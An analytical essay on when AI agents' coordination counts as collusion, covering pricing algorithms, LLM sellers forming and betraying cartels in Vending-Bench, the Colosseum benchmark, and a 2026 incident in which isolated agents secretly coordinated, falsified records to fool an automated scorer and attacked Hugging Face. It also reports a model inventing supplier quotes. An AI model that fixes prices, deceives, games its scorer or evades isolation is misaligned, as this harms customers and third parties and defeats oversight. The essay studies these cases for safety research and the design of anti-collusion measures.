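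The punishment was much milder than the grim rule, but a mild punishment can still make a price cut unprofitable. In the small game, if both sellers charge the low price for one round after a cut and then return to the high price, the cutter gets 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 5.8 over the two rounds, more than the 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4 it would have earned by keeping its price high. If the punishment lasts two rounds, the cutter earns 6.44 over three rounds, less than the 7.32 it would have earned by keeping its price high. A program that remembers only the last round could not keep track of a two-round punishment with just two prices, but it can with 15, because the prices on the way back up show how far the recovery has got.

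The programs typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. A shop that changed its price once a day would need almost 1,400 years for 500,000 rounds, though one that changed it every minute would need less than a year. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but a program that learned against a simulated rival might not cooperate as well with a real one.

### Petrol stations in Germany

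German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, provide evidence from a real market. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied them in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They had no list of the stations that used the software, so they looked for stations whose pricing habits had changed abruptly, such as how often they changed prices and how fast they reacted to competitors. Stations may adopt software for reasons that also affect their profits, such as better management, so the researchers used adoption decisions made at brand headquarters to predict which stations would adopt.

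Profit margins rose after stations adopted the software if they had competitors nearby, but not if they had none. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only where all the stations had adopted it. This pattern is hard to explain if the software merely predicted demand better, since a station without competitors would have benefited from that too. It suggests that the software weakened competition between the stations.

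It does not show how they did so, because the researchers could not force one station to cut its price and watch the others, as Calvano and colleagues had done. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, or a programmer may have written a rule to match any cut within minutes. This would make no difference under Harrington's definition, because a station that expects its rivals to match a cut at once has little reason to make one. It could matter to a court, because a person would have written the rule.

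### High prices from poor learning

Some economists doubt that learning programs are colluding when they charge high prices. In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Abada and Lambin (2023) simulated programs that buy, store and sell electricity from batteries. The programs soon reached results that looked collusive, but Abada and Lambin argue that the cause could be too little experimentation rather than a sophisticated strategy.

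This could happen with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 if two programs remember nothing about past prices except the average each price has earned. Early on, both might happen to try the low price in the same rounds and earn 1 each. Later, both might try the high price in the same rounds and earn 3 each. If they then stop experimenting, they will charge the high price for ever, because neither program's averages include the 5 it would earn by cutting its price alone.

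If a researcher forced one program to cut its price, the other would keep charging the high price, and the first would gain 2 every round. Because neither program punishes a price cut, they are not colluding in Harrington's sense. Both have failed to learn that cutting the price is more profitable, and they happen to benefit from each other's failure.

The forced price cut is therefore the most informative test in this literature. Calvano and colleagues' programs pass it, so poor learning cannot fully explain their prices. It may still explain how the programs arrived at those prices, since a program that had experimented more might have found a profitable way to undercut.

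### Sellers built on language models

A firm can use a language model to set prices without training it for thousands of rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave GPT-4 the role of a seller in a market much like Calvano and colleagues'. In each of 300 rounds, the model received the recent prices and sales, wrote plans for later rounds and chose a price. The researchers instructed it to pursue long-term profit and did not mention collusion.

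Two such sellers soon charged prices well above the competitive level. The researchers compared two sets of instructions, one of which included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices were lower with the reminder but still above the competitive level. Someone who wrote the instructions without the reminder could therefore have raised prices without intending to or noticing anything suspicious in the text.

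The models' plans often mentioned avoiding a price war, and sellers tended to follow changes in the competitor's price. Both findings fit a scheme in which sellers keep prices high because they expect cuts to provoke more cuts. The plans probably influenced the prices somewhat, because prices were higher when the researchers made plans open with concerns about a price war.

Unlike the Q-learning programs, GPT-4 had also been trained on a great deal of text about markets, so it may have learned before the game began that competitors were likely to retaliate. In that case, it did not have to discover punishment during the game, and the higher prices customers paid would stem from its training.

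Later experiments let sellers talk. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) put language models in a simulated market where buyers and sellers post offers continuously. Sellers colluded more when they could message each other, and some models colluded more than others. Pressure from an authority figure and oversight also affected how much they colluded. When sellers can talk, researchers can look for an agreement in their messages instead of inferring one from prices.

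### Price agreements between vending machines

The most explicit agreements appear in tests by Andon Labs, a company that has AI models run a simulated vending-machine business. In the Arena version, each model manages its own machine at a shared location and can email the others. Andon Labs has told models in this kind of test to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance, so they unsurprisingly look for ways to stop competing.

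Futurism describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, then congratulated itself on its "pricing coordination". Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, but less than earlier models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the next model, Claude Fable 5, was the only one to propose fixing prices when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other internal business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

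With so few runs, the difference is uncertain. If the two models were equally likely to form a cartel, a gap of at least five runs would occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent other agents roughly six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to make a deal. Andon Labs says the number of emails is not the whole explanation, because the share of emails about coordination was also more than twice as high for Fable 5. These are the company's own counts, and they depend on what it treats as a cartel.

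Some of the agreements did not last. In one run with three models, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), all the sellers bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and the other two agreed. Sol then cut its own price to $2.14.

Suppose 90 buyers all go to the cheapest machine. At a common price of $2.15, each seller would get 30 buyers and earn $19.50. By charging $2.14, Sol gets all 90 and earns $57.60, while the other two earn nothing. The agreement made the betrayal more profitable because the other two relied on it and left their prices high.

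Sol's conduct fits the agreement definition well, since the sellers discussed a price and accepted it. Under US law, real competitors who did this could be liable even if one of them never meant to keep the agreement. Sol's conduct does not fit the definition by Foxabbott and colleagues, at least while the other sellers keep to $2.15, because that definition requires every colluder to gain and the other two sellers look more like victims. Customers pay one cent less than the agreed price, but probably more than they would if all three had competed from the start.

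TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* says that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices and then broke 11 truces across all the runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. At one point Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, but it later proposed similar arrangements, such as splitting up the products so that the sellers would not compete on them.

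A model that often breaks price agreements is not obviously worse for customers than one that keeps them. A count of broken truces also doesn't show whether the other sellers retaliated, which Harrington's definition requires. TechRepublic also reports that Opus 5 invented quotes from competing suppliers when it negotiated. That was dishonest, but it wasn't collusion because Opus 5 acted alone.

### Planning to collude and not doing it

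*Colosseum* studies agents that are supposed to work as a team, unlike the vending-machine sellers, which were supposed to compete. Each agent controls some of the decisions, and a single formula scores the joint result. In one task, agents representing software engineers divide up work. In another, agents representing hospital departments schedule patients while a separate agent distributes supplies.

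The researchers call a group of at least two agents *Δ-collusive* if

*F*(best) − *F*(actual) ≥ Δ,

where *F* is the team's score, "best" is the best possible set of decisions, and "actual" combines the group's decisions with a baseline for everyone else's. Where nobody can be sure of the best result, the researchers replace it with what the team achieves in normal operation. If a team could score 20 and two agents' private plan brings it down to 17, the loss is 3.

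A second measure, *coalition advantage*, shows who bears the loss. The researchers first calculate each agent's *regret*, which is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own decision. They then subtract the group's average regret from the average regret of the other agents. If the two planners have regrets of 0 and 1, and two other agents have regrets of 2 and 4, the averages are 0.5 and 3, so the coalition advantage is 2.5.

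The two measures can give very different results, as they did in the hospital task. The researchers told some groups to earn as much as they could for themselves, in some cases without lowering the team's total. They told other groups to reduce the total even if they earned less themselves. When the agent in charge of supplies belonged to the group, the self-serving groups did well and left the team's loss about the same as with honest agents, between 0.04 and 0.09 on a normalised scale. The groups told to reduce the total raised the loss to between 0.16 and 0.3 and did worse themselves.

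Defining collusion by loss to the team therefore includes the saboteurs, who gained nothing, and largely misses the groups that enriched themselves. Foxabbott and colleagues' definition excludes the saboteurs because they did not benefit. It can include the groups that enriched themselves, because if a group gains while the total stays the same, somebody else must have lost.

In the main experiment, the researchers did not tell the agents to collude. They gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel to each other and compared the results with runs that had only a public channel. They tested 19 models with ten random starting points each. A language model rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

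Coalition advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, which the researchers describe as collusion in actions. But if the channel made no difference and coalition advantage was equally likely to rise or fall in each model, it would rise in at least 11 of them about one time in three. In the paper's own statistical test, coalition advantage rose by 0.31 on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true change could easily be zero or negative. The rating of the messages rose by 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71, which is unlikely to be chance.

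The agents thus wrote more messages that looked collusive without reliably gaining from it. The researchers call the more extreme cases "collusion on paper", where agents plan to collude in text but often choose actions that do not carry out the plan. To test whether the colluders did poorly because other agents had already taken the best tasks, the researchers let Kimi K2 colluders choose first. The colluders still did not do much better, and failed to take better options that were open to them.

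GPT-4.1 mini may be an exception. In runs with 50 starting points, its coalition advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. The researchers present this result as exploratory because they picked the model after it had already shown a large increase. When they told groups to maximise their own reward, both coalition advantage and the message rating rose clearly in 15 of the 19 models, so many models can evidently collude when asked to.

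The message ratings also call for caution, because one of the judging model's scales lists secrecy as a sign of strong collusion. Messages could therefore score higher partly because they were on a private channel, which the researchers had created. The paper includes a quite innocent example of what agents wrote there without prompting, in which one agent tells the other which task it will take and suggests that they avoid doing the same work twice. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having another way to communicate.

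Three people also rated 36 of the conversations. They agreed fairly well on whether collusion had occurred (0.76 on a standard scale where 1 is perfect), but less on whether agents had planned to persuade, deceive or manipulate others (0.51). If human readers disagree about which plans are manipulative, a single score from a language model should not settle the question.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

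In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but many found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of these agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

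Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They wanted the automated scorer to pass them anyway, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how it worked. This section covers only what to call their conduct.

The agents clearly cooperated. One agent coordinated large projects by assigning work to others, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that traced back to it. The agents developed conventions for claiming a job or telling others to stop, although they sometimes came into conflict. Some ran experiments to gather information for the rest, at the risk of failing their own task. A recruiter might point out to such an agent that its own score was already lost, which made the sacrifice smaller than it sounds. Even so, these agents supported each other more than the members of most cartels do.

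The agents were also not independent in the way that two firms are. About 95 per cent were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting all copies of a model as one agent would reduce the 700 participants to two, which is still enough for collusion.

**Secrecy.** At least 20 per cent of the agents whose records the investigators examined were clearly interested in altering those records. When the agents explained why, their aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not to hide from people. About 7 per cent of the records contained some falsified entries, and those the investigators found were small, obvious tests. In at least one case, an agent could have misled people by giving a harmless-sounding description to a malicious change it had submitted to Hugging Face.

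The agents were hiding something from a program that was supposed to judge them, but rarely from humans. Much of their conduct therefore counts as secret only if secrecy includes concealment from automated overseers as well as from people. The investigators relied heavily on other AI agents to read the records, and they warn that those agents made errors and may have been too charitable. Hiding from humans might therefore have been somewhat more common than the investigators found.

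**Benefit.** Hugging Face was clearly a victim, but it is less clear that the attackers gained. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents had a method for producing the right answer to any task within four hours. They kept working because they believed the scorer would also check how they had found the answer. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not switched on such a check. The attack was meant to get past an obstacle that did not exist, and the agents had found no general way around it by the end of the period under investigation.

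Foxabbott and colleagues' definition compares expected payoffs, so whether the attack counts as collusion depends on whose expectations are used. An agent that believed in the check could expect the attack to improve its chances. Someone who knew how the scoring worked would expect no gain, and some agents probably lost by spending time on the attack or damaging their own runs. Rose and colleagues used this case to argue against defining collusion by the colluders' gains, and the details support their argument.

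**Unwanted cooperation.** OpenAI had separated the agents and told them to solve their tasks in a particular way. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in, partly because they believed it would help the group and partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. That might reduce how much we blame the agents, if blame makes sense for them at all, but the cooperation was still unwanted.

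Hammond and colleagues introduce collusion as a failure that arises in competitive settings, such as markets. The agents at OpenAI were not competing, since one agent's success did not lower another's score. The broader phrase that Hammond and colleagues use, "unwanted cooperation", still fits. *Colosseum* cites the incident as an example of collusion for a secondary objective. However, its measure of loss would be hard to apply, because the agents never had a joint task whose score could fall.

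### A verdict on each case

The table applies five definitions to these cases. "Agreement" follows competition law loosely, since none of the simulated sellers is a real business. "Punishment" is Harrington's definition, and "victim" is the weak version of Foxabbott and colleagues' definition, with customers counted as players. In the last column, the cooperation is unwanted by the customers or by whoever runs the system.

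| Case | Secrecy | Agreement | Punishment | Victim | Unwanted cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning sellers | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sellers with high prices from poor learning | No | No | No | Yes | Doubtful, they do not respond to each other |
| German petrol stations | No evidence | No evidence | Possible | Probably | Probably |
| GPT-4 sellers | No | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
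| Vending-machine cartel that lasts | Unclear, the emails are private | Yes | Not shown | Yes | Yes |
| Sol's price floor | Sol hid its plan from its partners | Yes | No | No, the other sellers did not gain | Only until Sol's price cut |
| Private channel in *Colosseum*, no instruction to collude | Yes, by the researchers' design | Sometimes | No | Not reliably | Some plans, few clear results |
| Attack on Hugging Face | From the scorer, rarely from people | Yes, in many joint projects | No sign of it | Harm is clear, gain is doubtful | Yes |

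No case is collusion under all five definitions. The Q-learning sellers are a clear example for an economist, but a court would probably clear them. A court would probably find against Sol, though it is not a clear example for an economist. The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest case of unwanted cooperation, but an economist would find few rewards and punishments in it, because the agents mostly shared the same goal and did not need threats to keep cooperating.

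Whether sellers that cannot talk are colluding depends mainly on what happens after a price cut. If the rival responds and the cut stops being profitable, the high prices are collusive in Harrington's sense. If the Q-learning programs had ignored the forced cut, they would belong in the second row, even with the same prices and profits. The classification of the petrol stations could still change in either direction, because nobody has run that test on them.

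In the vending machine case, the emails show whether the sellers made an agreement, and the later prices show whether any of them kept it. A researcher would also need to know what the sellers charge when they can't email each other. If they still charge $3 for water, the agreement may not have affected the price.

Whether the behaviour in *Colosseum* is collusion depends mainly on whether a plan changes what the agents do. A plan that nobody carries out may still be an agreement, and a company that runs such agents would be right to worry about it, but it harms no one. The average results give reason to call the behaviour attempted collusion for now. GPT-4.1 mini is the model most worth testing again.

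In the July incident, the agents first messaged each other to ask for help with difficult tasks. If OpenAI had wanted them to share their work, this would have been ordinary teamwork rather than collusion. The attack still would not have been ordinary teamwork, because Hugging Face had never agreed to be part of the test.

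## Can cooperative ability be improved without aiding collusion?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face divided up work, shared discoveries and waited when another agent asked them to. A good software team does the same. A researcher who makes AI agents better at cooperating may therefore also make them better at colluding and at some things that are not cooperation.

### Skills with two uses

A negotiator who understands the other side can find a deal that suits both, or find the other side's weaknesses. When interests conflict, an agent has to learn to get others to believe what it says and to spot lies, and a liar benefits from both abilities. Dafoe and colleagues therefore warn that cooperative skills may also help with coercion, which they define as getting something from someone through threats or force.

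Commitment is the clearest example. Suppose a program threatens to wipe a rival's records unless the rival gives it 4 points. Wiping them would lose the program 1 point and the rival 10. If the rival refuses, the program would only lose by carrying out the threat, so the rival can ignore it. But if the program can bind itself in advance to carry out the threat, the rival does better to give up 4 points than to lose 10. The same ability would let the program make a believable promise to a partner.

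*Back-fire Risks*, a section of the Cooperative AI Foundation's course, adds punishment to the list. Social norms need someone to enforce them, but extortionists and cartels also use punishment. These skills are also hard to study separately. According to *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), persuasion, deception and coercion often work together, since a threat may succeed more easily when it comes with a reason to give in.

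Coercion harms the agent being threatened, while collusion between firms harms customers outside the agreement, so a safeguard against one may not work against the other.

### Would better cooperation be good overall?

Dafoe and colleagues still expect that large and widely shared gains in cooperative competence will tend to improve welfare overall. They call this the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial" and offer two theoretical arguments and one historical argument for it.

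Better cooperation directly helps those who cooperate, and harms outsiders only as a second-order effect. Dafoe and colleagues find it plausible that if everyone becomes a better cooperator, the direct gains will often outweigh any harm to outsiders, though they add that this depends on the social context.

"Second-order" describes how the harm arises, not how large it is. In the price story, the customers lost 6, which is more than the 4 the firms gained.

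So the overall effect depends on which agreements people and agents use their new skills to make. The arms agreement raised the social total by 8, and the price agreement lowered it by 2. If a share *s* of new agreements resemble the price agreement and the rest resemble the arms agreement, the average effect is 8(1 − *s*) − 2*s* = 8 − 10*s*, which is positive if *s* is below 80 per cent. However, a few very harmful agreements could outweigh all the others. If one agreement in 100 lowered the social total by 1,000 and the other 99 each raised it by 8, the average effect would be about −2.

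Outsiders can also use better cooperative skills to defend themselves. Suppose the two firms have 600 customers, and high prices cost each customer 0.01 and earn each firm 2. If joining a common effort costs each participant 3, nobody organises. If AI tools reduce that cost to 1, the firms form a cartel, but the customers still don't organise. Organising is worthwhile for them only if the cost falls below 0.01. They might then agree to buy from whichever firm cuts its price first, though each would still rather leave the effort to the others. A moderate improvement in cooperative skill can therefore be worse than none, even if everyone shares in it.

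Dafoe and colleagues argue that when both sides get better at coercion, their gains tend to cancel, just as two chess players who train equally hard stay evenly matched. Gains in cooperative skill, they argue, add up. They admit that the argument works best for threats that only transfer wealth. For destructive threats, they rely on deterrence and point out that the world has not seen more destruction since nuclear weapons were invented.

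Rivals can waste a great deal on staying evenly matched, as the two states in the arms story do. The record of deterrence is also short. If a nuclear war happened about once every 200 years on average, there would still be a two in three chance of getting through 80 years without one.

A larger gap in the argument is that it covers coercion but not collusion. Suppose steelmakers and coal producers buy from each other, and both industries learn to fix prices. Each gains 4 as a seller and loses 6 as a buyer, so the harms add up instead of cancelling, and each industry ends up 2 worse off.

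Dafoe and colleagues argue from history that better cooperation will plausibly favour larger and more inclusive groups. Large cooperative structures seem to have been more effective than small parasitic or rivalrous ones. Single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms, and tribes to cities and then to states.

But a group can be effective without being good for everyone it affects, or even for its own members. Many states grew by conquering their neighbours. Dafoe and colleagues say that competition between groups plausibly drove all these transitions, so the same history shows groups cooperating to defeat outsiders. That history gives some reason to expect cooperation on a larger scale, but much less reason to expect that outsiders will be safe in the meantime.

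### Choosing which skills to improve

Researchers could instead be selective about which cooperative skills they improve. Clifton and Martin (2022), in *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, argued that the Cooperative AI Foundation should concentrate on skills that robustly improve social welfare and avoid those that are "dangerously dual-use". The foundation describes the aim as significant progress on capabilities that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments, relative to progress on those that also help with deception, manipulation or taking power from others. Its course compares this to seat belts and fast cars, where the number of traffic deaths depends partly on which comes first.

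An example shows why the foundation wants robust gains. Suppose one project makes agents more persuasive, producing 10 units of benefit from good agreements and 4 units of harm from bad ones. Another lets agents verify each other's claims, producing 6 units of benefit and 0.5 units of harm. The first project looks slightly better, with a net benefit of 6 against 5.5. But if the harm from each is twice as large as estimated, the first project's net benefit falls to 2 and the second's to 5. A funder who cannot estimate the harm well therefore has a reason to prefer the second.

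Dafoe and colleagues suggest several skills and tools that may favour cooperation over coercion or deceit. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) repeats three of them: trusted mediators, reputation systems and hardware that can verify observations. The table also shows how a cartel could use each one.

| Skill or tool | Why it may favour cooperation | How a cartel could use it |
|---|---|---|
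| Cheap talk (messages that cost nothing and bind nobody) | Agents can ignore messages that do not benefit them | Firms suggest prices to each other |
| Trusted mediators and verifying hardware | They help honest agents more than liars | Firms check each other's sales |
| Reputation systems | Agents can avoid known cheats | Firms find partners who keep to price agreements |
| Contracts among several parties | Each party can refuse to sign | Firms fine members that cut prices |

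All of these protect the parties to an agreement from one another. The customers do not receive the messages or sign the contracts, so they get no such protection. A court can refuse to enforce a price-fixing contract, but that protection comes from the court, not from anyone's skill at making contracts.

It is also hard to measure whether a skill helps more than it harms. Clifton and Martin called their work on definition and measurement early-stage. The foundation's course says that what differential progress would look like in cooperative AI "does not yet have a clear answer". It advises researchers to consider the risks when choosing a project or deciding whether to publish, and to consult safety-minded colleagues.

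In *Welfare Diplomacy*, Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) tried to build the distinction between cooperation and collusion into a game. In the board game Diplomacy, seven European powers fight over supply centres, and an alliance can gain only at other players' expense. In the new version, each player's yearly score is the number of centres it holds minus the number of its military units, so a player with five centres and two units gets three points. All the players can therefore score well by disarming. Mukobi and colleagues wanted good play to depend more on cooperation among all the players than on betrayal or on agreements against some of them.

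Their main measure multiplies the players' average yearly scores instead of adding them. With three players, scores of 3, 3 and 3 give 27, while scores of 4, 4 and 1 give 16, although both sets add up to 9. Two players who gain by taking points from a third therefore lower the result. Agents built on GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, both now old models, did better than random play by disarming together, but other players could easily exploit them.

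The game still rewards a skill that cartels need. In a simplified version that Mukobi and colleagues analysed, players earn more by disarming early, but early disarmament is stable only if they can join forces to punish a player that rearms. In much the same way, firms that want to keep prices high have to join forces to punish a firm that undercuts them. Like the Concordia tests, the measure leaves out anyone who is not playing.

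### Does training for teamwork also teach collusion?

Improving cooperative abilities selectively will not help if useful and harmful coordination come from the same training. This is a central claim of the 2026 essay *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*. Developers train agents to coordinate on programming tasks that are too large for a single agent. Situations where we want coordination are structurally similar to those where we don't, so the essay concludes that it will be hard to teach agents to coordinate only when we want them to.

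The July 2026 incident gives this claim some support. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it believes unauthorised communication began as a "generalization from multi-agent training". During training, it saw rare cases in which agents without collaboration tools found their own ways to work together. The more severe forms became more common over a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident.

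That increase could have another cause. If agents that shared answers got higher rewards, training would have encouraged them to share even if they had never learned teamwork. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train two copies of a model identically, except that only one practises teamwork. They could then test both in a setting where agents should work alone. OpenAI has not reported such a comparison.

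In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson notes that Anthropic's agents also coordinated without permission during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. He says Anthropic probably trains agents for teamwork in a similar way, but has not confirmed it. He would be less worried if such training largely explained the coordination than if the agents had discovered coordination as a general strategy for getting rewards.

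Capable agents do not automatically work well together. *CooperBench* (2026) reports that coding agents working together did much worse than a single agent given the same total workload. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the researchers recommend training that rewards coordination, and contract-like agreements between agents. Developers therefore have a strong practical reason to train the ability that the essay warns about.

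An agent with cooperative ability will not necessarily use it to collude. Some agents that found the message board in July decided that the hacking was unethical and left. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, so those that left presumably had much the same abilities as those that stayed. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to break into computer infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. That test did not measure collusion, but it shows how much an agent's instructions and software can change what it does with the same skills.

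Training agents to compete can also lead to unwanted agreements. Anthropic's models formed cartels in the vending-machine tests. Anderson reports that the company attributed this and other misconduct to business training and to training meant to make models resist hostile agents. He says the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Claude Opus 4.8, but Andon Labs still found Opus 4.8 taking part in some price cartels.

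The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the essay's. Training for teamwork probably makes agents more able to collude, but whether they do so also depends on their instructions, incentives and other training. OpenAI is now trying to make its models less inclined to collude, without removing their ability to do so, by teaching them to distrust unauthorised instructions. It will be hard to tell whether this has worked. Zeng and Rudzicz warn that a model that refuses a secret tool described as unfair may not be refusing the capability itself.

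It also matters why agents cooperate. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* compares an agent that helps its copy because it cares about their group with one that helps because the two share a goal. Both agents behave the same way as long as their interests match their copies'. If the copy's reward then reduces the agent's own, the first agent should keep helping and the second should stop. Only the second is likely to respond to a method that sets colluders against each other.

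### How leniency makes colluders defect

Competition authorities use such a method against human cartels. A *leniency programme* offers immunity or a lower fine to a cartel member that confesses and provides evidence, with the best terms for the first to come forward.

Suppose two firms have colluded to fix prices, and each will pay a fine of 10 if the authority can prove it. If both stay silent, the authority has a 20 per cent chance of finding proof, so each firm expects to lose 2. If either firm confesses, the authority can prove the case against both. Under the leniency programme, the first firm to confess pays nothing. If both confess, each has an equal chance of being first and expects to lose 5.

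| Firm A, Firm B | Without leniency | With leniency |
|---|---|---|
| silent, silent | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |
| silent, confesses | −10, −10 | −10, 0 |
| confesses, silent | −10, −10 | 0, −10 |
| confesses, confesses | −10, −10 | −5, −5 |

Neither firm can gain by confessing without leniency, but with leniency each firm does better by confessing whatever the other does, since 0 is better than −2 and −5 is better than −10. Both firms would still prefer mutual silence to mutual confession, so the authority has deliberately created a Prisoner's Dilemma. Like the prosecutor in Tucker's story, the authority wants the players to defect, because outsiders benefit when they do. Firms that expect this might not form a cartel in the first place.

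The manufacturer MAN revealed the European truck cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. The European Commission fined the other manufacturers a total of €2.93 billion in 2016. Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco got reductions that depended on when and how much they had cooperated with the Commission.

Leniency works less well if the cartel still has a profitable future. If mutual silence also preserves future profits worth 3, each firm expects 3 − 2 = 1 from it, more than the 0 it would get by confessing. Mutual silence is then an equilibrium again, although mutual confession is one too. Raising the fine above 15 would restore the dilemma by making each firm's expected fine more than 3.

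### Which measures could work for AI agents?

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the measures people use against collusion into five groups and suggests a counterpart for each in multi-agent AI. The paper is mainly conceptual. It cites experiments on some of the measures but includes none of its own.

| Measure against human collusion | Possible counterpart for AI agents | An obstacle |
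|---|---|---|
| Fines, bans and prison | Lower rewards, fewer permissions or exclusion | It may be unclear which agent or developer is responsible |
| Leniency and rewards for informers | The first agent to report keeps its earnings | Agents may file false reports |
| Monitoring and audits | Records of agents' actions, with some random checks | Similar agents may act alike without coordinating |
| Market design, such as sealed bids | Less information about rivals, and more varied agents | Limits on communication also hinder useful teamwork |
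| Governance, such as rotating officials | Independent oversight, gradual release and human power to shut agents down | People cannot review millions of interactions |

Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation in which pricing programs paid a penalty for charging more than the market average, and collusion fell towards zero as the penalty rose. Such a rule does not require proof of an agreement, but it could also punish a seller that charges more because its product is better.

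In 2023, Banerjee proposed a form of leniency for pricing programs. It guarantees revenue to the first seller that cuts its price, but pays out only if the others punish that seller by cutting theirs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a seller that undercuts a grim player gets 5 once and then 1 in each later round. If the guarantee raises those later payments to 3, the seller gains 2 by undercutting and loses nothing afterwards. In theory, every seller then hurries to cut first, prices return to the competitive level, and nobody has to pay the guarantee.

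Both approaches depend on being able to hold an agent or its developer responsible. Investigators can often trace a human cartel to particular managers. But Idowu and colleagues say that it is extremely difficult to work out which part of a learning program's training led to collusion, and that punishing the company that uses the program may be unfair if nobody there intended the result.

An agent's identity is also less stable than a firm's. A developer can release a slightly changed copy without the original's record, which weakens any threat of future punishment. One suggestion for market design is to change the names under which agents meet so that they cannot form lasting partnerships, but this could make the problem worse. Sanctions would then work only if the overseer still knew which agent was which.

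Leniency depends on colluders knowing that they are colluding. A program that has learned to keep prices high may have no internal representation of collusion, and so nothing to confess. More capable agents could abuse a leniency scheme by colluding and then taking turns to report each other. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack might not have responded to an offer of immunity, since some had risked their own tasks to help the group.

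Idowu and colleagues also name a *boundary problem*, the difficulty of distinguishing harmful collusion from useful cooperation. An overseer needs to know how agents would behave without collusion, but for new uses of AI there may be no such baseline. If the overseer punishes every sign of coordination, agents may stop working together even when everyone would benefit.

Market design can avoid some of these difficulties because it can discourage collusion without anyone having to identify the colluders. In an open auction, cartel members can see when one of them bids against the others and retaliate immediately. Sealed bids hide the defection until it is too late to respond. An organiser can use sealed bids and still let the same agents talk freely on a joint project, so discouraging collusion this way doesn't require making them worse at cooperating.

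Sealed bids discourage collusion by giving each bidder an incentive to break the agreement. But two copies of one model might both keep to it, because each predicts that the other will reason the same way. Idowu and colleagues therefore recommend using models from different developers. They cite a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues in which collusion among language-model agents fell when there were more agents and their algorithms were more varied.
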